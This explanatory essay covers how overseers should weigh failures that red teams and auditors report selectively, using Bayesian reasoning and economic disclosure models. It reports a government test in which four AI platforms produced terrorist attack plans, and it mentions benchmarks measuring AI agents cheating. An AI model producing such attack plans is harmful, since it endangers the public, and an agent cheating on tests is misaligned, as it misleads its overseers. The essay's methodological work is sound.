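# How to weigh evidence from red teams, auditors and critics who report only the faults they find

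## Why a reported fault cannot be taken at face value

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to learn how it fails. AI companies, government bodies and outside researchers now routinely red-team AI models, mostly by writing prompts meant to draw out behaviour that the developer has tried to prevent. Auditors do a related job on companies and their records, and AI critics are models trained to point out mistakes in another model's work. All of these fault-finders search for failures and generally report the worst ones they find. Somebody else, the overseer, then has to decide how bad the system is, and usually sees the findings (the reported failures) but little of the search behind them.

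Such findings can be true in every detail and still mislead, because someone chose them for the side they support. Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, call this kind of selected evidence "filtered evidence". The forum's entry *Filtered Evidence* describes it as potentially very misleading but still useful to a careful reader.

In a case from November 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of the US Congress, covertly tested the four most-used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, who takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, had asked GAO to look into how people could misuse commercial AI. Mascaro reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) that each platform produced a plan for a terrorist attack in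 under 12 hours. Two produced plans for a bombing with mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. Hassan announced hearings and said that someone will eventually use AI to carry out a major attack unless Congress acts. In this case, the platforms are the systems, GAO is the fault-finder, and Hassan's committee is the overseer.

Even if GAO got every fact right, it is unclear how worried the committee should be. GAO's job was to look for misuse, and a competent team doing that will probably find some in any current system. So the committee needs to know how much more likely this report would be if the platforms were dangerous than if they were tolerably safe.

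### Odds before and after a report

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use here in its odds form. The overseer starts with prior odds, which are the probability that the system is bad divided by the probability that it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the system is bad than if it is acceptable. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds:

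posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the overseer starts with odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance, that the system is bad. If the system were bad, the red team would produce a report like this one 90% of the time. If it would do so only 30% of the time for an acceptable system, the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the probability rises to 43%. But if it would do so 85% of the time for an acceptable system, an identical report would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and raise the probability only to 21%.

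Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, bases an account of AI testing on this ratio. Kaur points out that a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about which kind was tested, however high its success rate. Real testing comes close to this, since the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If every system has a flaw that testers can find, the mere fact that they found one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But the systems differed in how much effort it took to break them. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one of two models released six months apart as to break the other.

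### Updating on the report

An overseer should update on the fact that a particular process reported a fault, not on the fault alone. Treating selected evidence as a random sample is called selection neglect, and it is an easy mistake to make.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and then announces that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided which flips to mention.

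If the speaker had chosen flips 4, 6 and 9 beforehand and would have reported them however they fell, the three heads would make the odds 8 to 1 in favour of the heads-favouring coin. Each head is twice as likely from that coin as from a tails-favouring one, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Now suppose the speaker always names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three. A heads-favouring coin produces three or more heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, and a tails-favouring coin does so 70% of the time. Which flips the speaker names favours neither coin, so the announcement favours the heads-favouring coin by only 99.7/70, or about 1.42 to 1.

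If instead the speaker names every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and each tail halves the odds. Three doublings and seven halvings bring the odds to 1 to 16, so an announcement that seemed to favor heads is strong evidence for tails. If the speaker names the first three heads and then stops, the strength of the evidence falls in between, since flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 must have been tails and only flip 10 remains unknown.

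| How the speaker chose the flips | Odds that the coin favours heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Always names three heads if there are three | 1.42 to 1 | 59% |
| Names the first three heads | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Names every head | 1 to 16 | 6% |

Most red-team reports resemble the second row. They give the reader a handful of striking examples, but testing a much better system would have produced a handful too. A fixed set of test prompts with every result published resembles the first row, and a complete log of failures over a known number of attempts resembles the last.

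The computer scientists Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, give the exact condition under which an overseer may ignore how a report came to be made and simply update on the reported fact. The report has to be equally probable in every state of the world compatible with it. Statisticians call this "coarsening at random". Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely and is guaranteed only when each state of the world allows just one possible report.

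In an old puzzle, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. Suppose a knows the jailer never names c if he can avoid it, and the jailer names c. If a knew only that c will die, a and b would have equal chances of being spared. But the jailer would have named b if b were going to die, so a can conclude that b will be spared and that he himself will be executed. The same reasoning can work in a system's favour. If a capable red team always leads with its most serious finding, and its report leads with something mild, the overseer has learned that the team found nothing serious.

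### Possible, frequent, or worse than another system

How much selective reporting weakens the evidence depends on what the overseer wants to conclude. It hardly affects the easiest conclusion, that a failure is possible, because one real example is enough, no matter how many other attempts failed or why the team chose to show this one. Kaur calculates that if a procedure wrongly reports a failure with probability ε, a reproduced finding has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε in favor of the system being able to produce the output at all. With a 5% error rate, that is 20 to 1. GAO's plans are good evidence of this kind because they show that each of the four platforms could produce an attack plan in the spring of 2026 with the safeguards it had then.

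A collection of worst cases can't establish how often a failure happens, because it has no denominator. Estimating the frequency also requires some link between the test and ordinary use. Kaur argues that a result on test prompts puts no limit on the rate of harm in deployment without an assumption about how the test prompts relate to the deployment prompts, and this applies to failures as well as successes. Fault-finders often acknowledge the limitation. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it wrote, in a passage that VentureBeat quoted, that it was looking for the most concerning actions a model might try and was not estimating how likely they were in the real world. Hassan's "when, not if" is a forecast about frequency. It may well be right, but four successful tests do little to support it without further premises about who wants to mount such attacks and what has been stopping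 them.

Selective reporting most distorts claims that one system is worse than another, because faults can be selected differently for each system. Such comparisons usually use the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a test marks as achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates compare unlike things. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that more data would not fix. The same mistake is easy to make in red teaming. A system that fails on 5% of single attempts will fail at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time, so it looks far worse than a system that fails on 20% of attempts but faced only one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists other factors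 that affect red-team results, including who is on the team, what instructions they had, how many rounds of attack they ran and which tools the model could use.

GAO's results don't allow the four platforms to be ranked on a common task, because two produced one kind of plan and two produced another. A better source for comparison is something like Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which a security company runs its own benchmarks on each new release and publishes every result. Its figure for cheating by AI agents is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This design has weaknesses too, such as scenarios that may not resemble real work, but it avoids selective publication.

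### Selection and false findings are separate problems

A false finding is a reported failure that proves not to be one when checked. The attack plan might never have worked, or the grader (the person or program that judges whether each output is a failure) might have marked a harmless answer as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the grader as an often highly imperfect stand-in for the standard people care about.

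Verifying a reported fault guards against error but does not correct for selection. In the coin example, flips 4, 6 and 9 really did come up heads, but an overseer who watched a recording of those three flips would know no more about which coin it was. To correct for selection, the overseer has to learn about the search, but overseers with a limited budget may well spend it on verification instead.

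The longer the search, the more important it is to check a reported fault, even when the claim is only that the fault can occur. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and a perfectly safe system produces 300 outputs, the chance of at least one false finding is about 95%. A fault-finder who reports only the flagged outputs will then report the grader's mistakes as faults.

### Two ways to get the correction wrong

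An overseer who knows that reported faults are selected may start dismissing every unwelcome finding because a red team went looking for it. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against turning selection into a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that works equally well against anything. In its example, a clever arguer, paid to sell a box, truthfully points out that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds in them have blue stamps more often than empty ones do. The stamp is still evidence of a diamond, whatever the arguer's motive. Selection shrinks a finding's likelihood ratio by some amount, which the overseer has to estimate instead of setting the ratio to 1 by default.

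The discount can be small even when the reporter is trying to deceive. A LessWrong post, *Deception by cherry picking*, imagines 2,000 flips of the same sort of coin, from which a manipulator picks 100 that include 70 heads. In a random sample, 70 heads and 30 tails would double the odds of a heads-favouring coin 40 times over. If the manipulator could pick any 100 flips, the sample is worthless as evidence, because even a tails-favouring coin would have produced hundreds of heads to pick from. If the 100 flips had to be consecutive, the evidence is still overwhelming. There are only about 1,900 such runs, and picking the best of them accounts for at most about 11 doublings, which leaves 29, or odds of several hundred million to one. The post offers its general formula, the apparent evidence minus the length of the shortest description of the sample, as a conjecture, but the reasoning behind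 it is sound in this case. An overseer can therefore reduce the discount needed by limiting in advance what a fault-finder may pick from.

The opposite mistake is to combine findings as if each were an independent sample. An overseer who receives ten findings and treats each as 2-to-1 evidence would multiply them to get about 1,000 to 1. The second row of the coin table shows the error. Three heads at 2 to 1 each would make 8 to 1 if they were independent samples, but the announcement was only 1.42-to-1 evidence because there were nearly always three heads to announce. The overseer has to weigh the report as a whole, by comparing how probable a report with ten such findings would be for a bad system and for an acceptable one. If the contract calls for ten findings, the fact that there are ten is very weak evidence.

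Probes within a single search can also lack independence. If an expert sends a hundred probes, adjusting each based on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would need a different operator, with nothing carried over from the first.

### Whether it matters why the search stopped

Many Bayesians accept the stopping rule principle, which seems to contradict all of this. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* gives a standard statement of it: the decision about when to stop collecting data is irrelevant to how strong the evidence is. Yudkowsky defends the principle in *Beautiful Probability* with an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Two medical researchers try the same treatment. One planned to stop at 100 patients. The other had staked a reputation on the treatment and meant to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60%. Both stop at 100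 patients with 70 cures. Yudkowsky concludes that the two results are equally strong evidence, whatever the researchers privately hoped for.

A red team that keeps attacking until something breaks looks much like the second researcher, which raises the question of whether the overseer has to care about the team's motives. A commenter under *Deception by cherry picking* compared Yudkowsky's two essays and said they contradict each other.

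The stopping rule principle is compatible with discounting selective reports. Suppose someone flips a coin until the third head appears and then reports the complete sequence, with heads on flips 4, 6 and 9 and tails on the other six. The evidence is 1 to 8 for a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time over one that lands heads one-third of the time. As the principle requires, it would also be 1 to 8 if the person had planned on nine flips from the start. Now suppose the same person reports only "I got three heads". Either coin would produce three heads eventually, so the evidence is 1 to 1, but an overseer who read the report as a sample of three flips would have said 8 to 1. Jaynes's researchers reported every patient. A commenter on *Beautiful Probability* described a researcher who treats patients in batches of 100, throws away any batch with 60 cures or fewer, and publishes the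 first one that does better. That researcher's 70 cures are much weaker evidence, because readers never see the discarded batches.

Even with full reporting, the principle holds only if the decision to stop depends entirely on data that the overseer also has. In the comments under his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should start at one half and climb with each point the clever arguer makes. It should then drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because the listener learns that no more points are coming. Another commenter asked what would follow if lightning struck the arguer dead in mid-speech. In that case the belief should not drop, because the arguer's silence is unrelated to how many points were left. Fault-finders can stop for either kind of reason, so the same two findings are more worrying if the team stopped because it ran out of money than if it stopped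 because it ran out of ideas.

### When the overseer cannot model the reporter

All of this assumes that the overseer can say how the fault-finder would have behaved in each possible world. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, has argued that nobody can do this in the fully general case. His post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) describes a listener who trusts a speaker to say only true things but is unsure what rule the speaker uses to choose among them. An open-minded Bayesian listener should give some probability to every rule a computer could follow.

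If the speaker recites the theorems that follow from the standard axioms of arithmetic one after another, the listener will eventually be more than 50% confident that this speaker will state every theorem and nothing else. Because the listener also believes that whatever the speaker states is true, the listener must already be more than 50% confident in every theorem, including those not yet stated, and less than 50% confident in every statement that the axioms refute. Checking which side of 50% a statement falls on would then separate the provable statements from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no computer program can do that for all statements, so no listener whose beliefs a computer could work out can meet all the conditions.

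This result counts against the idea that ideal Bayesian reasoning about a reporter is just ordinary reasoning done more carefully. It is less clear how much it should trouble a Senate committee. The proof assumes a listener who takes every computable rule seriously and immediately works out all the consequences, and a speaker who never stops talking. A red team files one report, and the overseer can learn a lot from it by roughly estimating how probable such a report is from a bad system and from an acceptable one.

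Often even those numbers are uncertain because the overseer doesn't know how the fault-finder chose what to report. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update without knowing the selection rule. In its simplest example, someone rolls a die and reveals either that the result is among 1, 2, 3 and 4 or that it is among 3, 4, 5 and 6. On hearing the first message, most people would put the chance of a three at 1/4. If the reporter picks between the messages at random whenever both are true, the chance is 1/6. If nobody knows how the reporter picks, but threes and fours get the same treatment, it could be anything from 0 to 1/4. An overseer can do the same with a red-team report by working out the answer under each plausible selection rule and seeing how far apart the answers are. For Yudkowsky's coin, they run from 6% to 89%, and an honest account of how the speaker picked the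 first three heads would narrow that range much more than a fourth head would.

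## Theory: one advocate who chooses what to show

An overseer who does not know how a fault-finder chose the findings can sometimes infer it from what the fault-finder wants. Economists have modeled this since around 1980. In these models, an advocate holds some evidence and decides which parts to show the overseer, who sees only those parts before acting. The advocate can leave evidence out but can't forge it, and wants to push the overseer's opinion as far as possible in one direction, whatever the truth is.

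Most of this literature is about sellers, drug companies or job applicants, who want to look good. A fault-finder wants the system to look bad, so evidence of failure helps its case. Most results still hold if the labels for good and bad evidence are swapped, but a few change.

### Why an advocate might show everything

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that an advocate may disclose everything even when nobody requires it. Suppose a red team has run one test that gives a severity score from 0 to 10, with all scores equally likely, and the overseer knows the team has a score. If the overseer took silence to mean an average score of 5, every team with a score above 5 would speak up. Silence would then mean a score between 0 and 5, or 2.5 on average, so teams with a 3 or a 4 would speak up too. The argument repeats until only a team with a score of 0 has no reason to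 speak. Economists call this unravelling. The overseer therefore reads silence as the worst case for the advocate, which for a red team means that the system passed.

Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, lists the conditions the argument needs. The advocate must have the information without having chosen how hard to look for it, and everyone must know that the advocate has it. Disclosure must place no burden on the advocate, who must have room to show all of the information. The overseer must be able to verify whatever the advocate discloses.

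Of these conditions, a red team comes closest to meeting the one on verification, since the overseer can often rerun an attack. It usually fails the others. Disclosure can do harm, because publishing a working attack may help criminals. The team decides how long to search, and its report has room for perhaps a dozen examples out of thousands of attempts. The overseer often doesn't know which tests the team ran.

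In 1985, Ronald Dye analysed what happens when the overseer is unsure whether the advocate has any evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the red team never ran its test. A team with a low score can then pass for a team with no score. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by behaving differently, teams show scores above about 4.1 and hide the rest, and an overseer who hears nothing estimates the score at 4.1. If the overseer were 90% sure that the team had run the test, the cutoff would fall to 2.4. Unravelling is therefore less complete when the overseer is less sure that a test took place, and the overseer can partly restore it by finding out which tests were run.

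### Showing the worst few of many

Dye's advocate has at most one result to hide, but a red team has many, and its main decision is which to report. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) models this decision, building on Milgrom's model, and tests the new model on students. In it, the advocate holds N pieces of evidence and may show at most K of them, and the overseer knows both numbers.

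In their example there are two urns, each equally likely to be the one in use. In one urn, 45% of the balls are marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. The other has the same percentages in reverse order, so 10% of its balls are A's. The advocate knows which urn is in use, draws N balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and shows at most K of them. For a red team, the urn with many A's represents a bad system and the other an acceptable one. Each draw is a test, and an A is the most serious kind of failure.

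Economists usually study the equilibrium in which the advocate shows the K most extreme results, but there are others. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) describes equilibria of a related model in which advocates hold back their strongest evidence, because anyone who saw it would conclude that the advocate was hiding a lot of weak evidence. Such beliefs are consistent but strange. Farina and colleagues show that, in their own model, "show the K highest" is the only equilibrium in which the overseer always responds more strongly to stronger evidence.

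If the advocate may show one ball and shows an A, the overseer learns only that at least one of the N balls was an A. The probability of that is 1 − 0.55^N for the bad urn and 1 − 0.9^N for the acceptable one.

| Balls drawn (N) | Chance of an A, bad urn | Chance of an A, acceptable urn | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the bad urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 1.53 | 0.60 |
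| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 1.005 | 0.50 |

An overseer who ignores selection will answer 0.82 in all three cases. After 50 draws the correct answer is 0.50, the overseer's starting point. If the list of possible grades is fixed and even an acceptable system sometimes produces the worst one, a long enough search will find the worst grade whether or not the system is acceptable. The advocate then shows the same grade in both cases, so the overseer learns nothing from it.

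The rarer the failure, the longer the search must be before finding one becomes weak evidence. If A's made up only 0.45% of the bad urn and 0.1% of the acceptable one, an A found in ten draws would still put the probability that the urn is bad at 0.82, and it would take about a thousand draws to lower that to 0.61. A red team's thousand attempts may therefore be a long search for a rude answer but a short one for a working plan to attack a power grid.

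Farina and colleagues prove that, for a given number of draws (N), letting the advocate show more of them (raising K) always makes the advocate's message more informative. Three A's are weaker evidence when the advocate picks them from more draws. They give a probability of 0.93 when picked from ten draws, but only 0.53 when picked from 50.

Lowering N for a given K doesn't always have that effect. Farina and colleagues measure information by the correlation between the truth and the overseer's estimate. With three balls shown, the correlation is 0.70 if the advocate drew only three, 0.85 if ten, and 0.24 if 50. With one ball shown, it rises from 0.48 for a single draw to about 0.59 for four, then falls to 0.45 for ten and 0.05 for 50.

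This is because a longer search makes a weak report more revealing. If the advocate drew one ball and it is a B, that favours the bad urn slightly, by 5 to 4. If the advocate drew ten and the best of them is a B, the odds are about 127 to 1 in favour of the acceptable urn, because the bad urn almost never yields ten balls without an A. Farina and colleagues call this the "revelation effect". The acceptable urn yields no A in ten draws 35% of the time, so the overseer often benefits from the longer search. In 50 draws this happens only 0.5% of the time, and the "imitation effect" matters more, because acceptable systems nearly always have something just as alarming to show. Up to a point, then, an overseer should want a red team to search harder, because having nothing serious to report is then stronger evidence that the system is acceptable.

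### When the worst result is better evidence than a random one

Unlimited search ruins the evidence from the urns because no ball can be worse than an A. But when results lie on an open-ended scale, selected evidence can be more informative than the same amount of random evidence, as Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found in *Strategic Sample Selection*. They compare an overseer who sees K random results with one who sees the K highest out of N and knows N.

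In the simplest case, each result is a measure of how bad the system is, plus random noise. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The worst (highest) of ten results will be about 1.54 too high on average, but the overseer knows this and can subtract it. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only 0.59, so the worst result measures the system more precisely than one picked at random. If the noise is exponential, with a longer tail of high values, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.24, and the worst result is less precise than one picked at random.

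The exact condition depends on the shape of the curve −log(−log F(x)), where F(x) is the probability that the noise in one result is below x. The probability that all N noise terms are below x is F(x)^N, so the curve for N results is the curve for one result moved down by log N. If the curve is a straight line, which happens only for the Gumbel family of noise distributions, moving it down is the same as moving it to the right, so selection adds a constant to the noise and changes nothing else. If the curve gets steeper as x rises, as it does for normal noise, selection pushes low values up further than high ones, and the results bunch together. If it gets flatter, they spread out. For one reported result, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, if the overseer knows N, more selection always helps the overseer when the curve gets steeper and always hurts when it gets flatter. For several reported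 results they need a somewhat stronger condition, which the normal and exponential distributions also satisfy.

An endless search reveals the truth exactly when the noise is normal, but reveals nothing in the case of the urns. In general, the result depends on the hazard rate, which is the density of the noise at some value divided by the probability of exceeding that value. If the hazard rate grows without limit, the highest results cluster ever more tightly around a predictable point as the search continues, so the overseer can infer the truth from them. Exponential noise has a constant hazard rate, so the overseer's error never disappears.

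For red teaming, this favors severity scales that can still distinguish between very bad results. If a team can only mark an attack as successful or unsuccessful, a long enough search will produce a success against almost any system. If the team measures how much damage each attack did, the worst result may still distinguish one system from another after thousands of attempts. But the theorem depends on the bad system shifting every result by the same amount, and a real system may be ordinary on nearly every prompt and terrible on a few. The theorem also compares the worst results only with an equal number of random ones, and seeing all ten results is always at least as good as seeing just the worst.

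It can also matter whether the advocate reports the highest or the lowest result. With exponential noise, the highest of ten results is a poor measurement, but the lowest is an excellent one, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the noise can't fall below a fixed minimum. So if a system's safety scores have a fixed minimum and a long upper tail, a critic who reports the lowest score tells the overseer more than a developer who reports the highest. Di Tillio and colleagues state the mirror-image condition for advocates who show the lowest results, and an overseer has to check that condition if a fault-finder picks the lowest scores on a safety test.

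In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues consider an overseer who assumes that a result is random when it is in fact the higher of two. If the overseer starts undecided and the noise is symmetric, the extra false alarms exactly cancel out the extra bad systems caught, so the overseer is no worse off than with a truly random result. If the overseer starts strongly inclined to clear the system and the noise is normal, the selection helps, because the overseer sets such a high bar for rejection that few acceptable systems reach it, even with the higher of two results. An overseer who knows about the selection does at least as well in every case, but the harm from overlooking it depends on where the overseer starts.

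The same draft gives a reason for tolerating selection. Suppose searching takes a lot of work and the overseer insists on an unselected sample. In one symmetric example, the advocate then persuades the overseer half the time, no more often than by sending nothing, so the advocate doesn't search. If the overseer instead lets the advocate show the better of two results, the advocate succeeds more than half the time and may take part, which gives the overseer some evidence instead of none. A red team on a fixed fee doesn't need this incentive, but an unpaid outside critic might.

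### When the overseer does not know how much there was

All these corrections use N, which an overseer often does not know. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) models an advocate who has a large dataset and can show any subset of it, of any size. The overseer can check that each observation is real but not that the set is complete. In Gao's equilibrium, the advocate trims the data until it looks like the complete dataset of someone with a better case.

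Suppose a bad system fails 40% of test runs and an acceptable one fails 10%, and the overseer considers the two equally likely. A red team has either 250 runs or 1,000, also with equal probability. A team with 1,000 runs on an acceptable system will have about 100 failures and 900 passes. It can delete 750 of the passes and report 250 runs with a 40% failure rate, which is what an honest team with 250 runs would find on a bad system. An overseer who receives this report must still consider the two systems equally likely, even though every run is real. A report of 1,000 runs with 400 failures is conclusive, because no team in the example could produce it from an acceptable system by deleting passes.

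This helps the big team and hurts the small honest one, which meets with suspicion even though it shows everything it has. In fault-finding, a lone researcher with a serious finding is distrusted because of the tricks a well-funded team could have played. Gao shows that the problem shrinks as the overseer becomes surer of how much data the advocate had, and disappears when the overseer knows. In the example, the small team could dispel the suspicion with a trustworthy record that it had paid for only 250 runs.

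Gao's model does not fit red teams exactly, because it assumes that the amount of data is unrelated to how bad the system is. A red team may stop as soon as it finds something terrible and keep going if it doesn't. *Strategic Costly Sample Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2025), an unfinished paper, allows for this. Its advocate pays for each draw and shows only the highest, and the overseer never sees how many draws there were. An advocate who knows that the truth is unfavourable may search harder to match what a favourable truth would have produced. This happens most when the best possible result is only slightly more likely under the favourable truth, and it makes the report less informative. Under other conditions, letting the advocate choose how hard to search makes the report more informative.

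Lauermann and Wolinsky also find that the search is pure waste for the advocate. An overseer who reasons correctly can't end up more convinced, on average, than at the start, so the advocate spends heavily just to avoid looking weak. The total cost is substantial even if each draw costs little, but it would be small if the overseer could see the number of draws. A red team's long search is more useful, because a developer can fix the faults it uncovers.

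### Further tests in private

An advocate may also publish one test and then run others in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, mention drug companies, which register some trials in advance and can run more after approval. They cite a finding that of 4,209 trials legally required to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9% did so within the one-year deadline.

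One of their examples also fits a red team. The overseer does nothing if the probability that the system is bad is below 1/3, issues a warning if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and bans the system if it is above 2/3. A public test puts the probability at 1/2, so the overseer would issue a warning. The red team can then run a decisive test in private. If the test shows that the system is bad, the team publishes the result and the overseer bans the system. If it shows that the system is fine, the team says nothing and hopes the overseer will still issue the warning.

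An overseer who expects this will treat silence after the public test as a good sign for the system. If q is the probability that the team could run the decisive test, silence lowers the probability that the system is bad from 1/2 to (1 − q)/(2 − q). When q is more than 1/2, that falls below 1/3 and the overseer drops the warning. This happens even if the red team ran no further tests, because it can't prove that it ran none.

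As in Gao's model, the problem arises because the overseer is unsure what the advocate could have done. Dai and colleagues point out that if the overseer knows the advocate can run at most ten further tests, the advocate can prove that nothing is missing by running ten and disclosing them all, even if some are meaningless. If the overseer is nearly certain of the number, the advocate can still do almost as well as if no private tests were possible. A fault-finder therefore has its own reasons to accept a fixed allowance of queries on a platform where the overseer counts them.

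The suspicion can also push an advocate towards better tests. In Lou's example, a professor wants a pay rise from a dean who thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. The dean will give a small rise if that estimate reaches 40% and a large one if it reaches 80%. If secret follow-up tests were impossible, the professor would choose a lax test that good research always passes and bad research passes 3/8 of the time. A pass would raise the dean's estimate to exactly 40%. But the professor could then secretly run a decisive test and hide a failure, so the dean will discount the pass. The professor does better with a test that bad research passes only 1/16 of the time. A pass on that test raises the estimate to 80%, which already earns the large rise, so no further result could help the professor. A red team in this situation would do well to publish a test so strict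 that it has no reason to look for stronger evidence.

Reports can also pass from a tester to a manager to a journalist, and each of them can leave things out. Antić and Pei model a chain of people who each add one signal of their own, choose what to pass on, and want the next person to lean the same way. As messages become more reliable, people pass on less, until only the most favourable kind of signal remains. This is the reverse of Dye's result, in which an advocate who is more likely to have evidence hides less of it. Each signal passed on also implies that somebody dropped another set of weaker signals, so only a very strong signal is worth mentioning. Real chains are shorter, and a journalist may not share the tester's aims, but an overseer at the end of the chain should expect to see only the most extreme findings.

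### What these models can establish

The models show that a longer search does not always weaken selected evidence, and that the overseer should not always forbid selection. They also show that an overseer should ask how many attempts there were, how many the fault-finder was free to show, whether the severity scale has a ceiling, and what else the fault-finder could have done in private.

These models can't be used to work out how much to discount a real report, because that depends on failure rates that the models take as given. If the acceptable urn had 1% A's instead of 10%, an A picked from ten draws would give a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.60. The only way to get that percentage is to run the same search on systems whose quality is already known.

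The assumption that the N results are independent draws fits red teaming worst. If each of 50 attempts builds on the last, Kaur would count them as a single trial, and the formula with 0.9^50 no longer applies. The overseer then has to estimate how often that kind of team succeeds against an acceptable system, instead of calculating it from the number of prompts.

The advocate's motives are also simpler in the models than in practice. A company's own red team may want the product to ship, and an outside team may hold back a doubtful finding to protect its reputation. Even a team that wants the system to look bad could follow more than one reporting rule in equilibrium, and the overseer can't work out which from theory alone. The overseer can remove some of this uncertainty by writing the rule into the assignment, for example by asking for the three most serious results from exactly 200 logged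 attempts.

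## Theory: adding an advocate for the other side

A red team that reports only failures usually has an opponent in the developer, who would rather report only successes. Courts deal with one-sided evidence by hearing both sides, and AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, rests on the same idea. If the two sides' selective reporting cancelled out, the overseer could take both reports at face value without working out how either side had chosen its evidence. Economists have found conditions under which this happens, but most of those conditions require the two sides to be more evenly matched than a red team and a developer usually are.

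### Why opposed interests can bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Suppose a system's true severity score is 5 and both sides could prove it. If the red team's evidence leaves the overseer believing 8, the developer gains by showing the rest, and the red team gains by doing the same if the developer's evidence leaves the overseer believing 3. Both sides are content to add nothing only when the overseer believes 5. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica say full disclosure requires that some party want the truth known, whatever it is.

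A single advocate revealed everything only if the overseer was suspicious enough to assume the worst about anything left unsaid. Adding an opposing advocate can help even a trusting overseer reach the truth, because each side exposes what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed overseer, but that it can make up for those weaknesses if the overseer is trying to advance the parties' welfare or if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two red teams that both want to raise the alarm don't have opposed interests in this sense, and neither do a developer and an auditor that hopes the developer will hire it again.

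### A biased jury that ignores selection

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reached a similar conclusion for parties who have to pay for their evidence. The jury in their model starts out biased and treats selected evidence as a random sample, but it still makes the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

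In *Strategic behavior at trial*, Botelho (2001) explains the model with a coin. Both litigants know how often the coin lands heads, and the jury has to estimate it. Each litigant pays a constant price per flip. The plaintiff reports only heads and the defendant only tails. The jury adds the reported heads and tails to an imaginary tally that represents its bias, then takes the proportion of heads as its estimate.

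In red teaming, each flip is a test run and heads is a failure. If the system fails on 20% of runs, the red team needs five runs on average to find a failure it can report, while the developer needs only 1.25 to find a pass. The jury's estimate is correct because the rarer result takes more runs to find.

Let F and P be the failures and passes in the jury's tally, including the imaginary ones, and let f be the true failure rate. One more failure raises the estimate, F/(F + P), by about P/(F + P)², and one more pass lowers it by about F/(F + P)². A failure costs 1/f runs on average and a pass costs 1/(1 − f). Each side stops when the next item is worth only what it costs. If both pay the same per run and care equally about the estimate, then at that point

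P/F = (1 − f)/f

and the estimate equals f. The bias drops out because each side adjusts to it. A red team facing an overseer who is already alarmed doesn't need to produce as many failures.

The table shows cases in which the true failure rate is 20%. In every row except the fourth, moving the estimate from 0 to 100% is worth as much to each participating side as 1,000 of the red team's runs cost.

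| Situation | Overseer's starting estimate | Failures reported | Passes reported | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched sides, weak prior | 50% | 31 | 127 | 20% |
| Evenly matched sides, strong prior | 80% | 12 | 123 | 20% |
| No developer, weak prior | 50% | 12 | 0 | 93% |
| Stakes a tenth as high, strong prior | 80% | 0 | 15 | 50% |
| Developer's runs cost a tenth as much, weak prior | 50% | 4 | 189 | 2% |

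The third and fourth rows show why both sides have to take part. In the third, a dozen failures are enough to mislead an overseer who hears only from the red team. In the fourth, the red team benefits from the overseer's bias but has too little at stake to add to it, and the developer stops correcting the bias when the overseer is only halfway to the truth.

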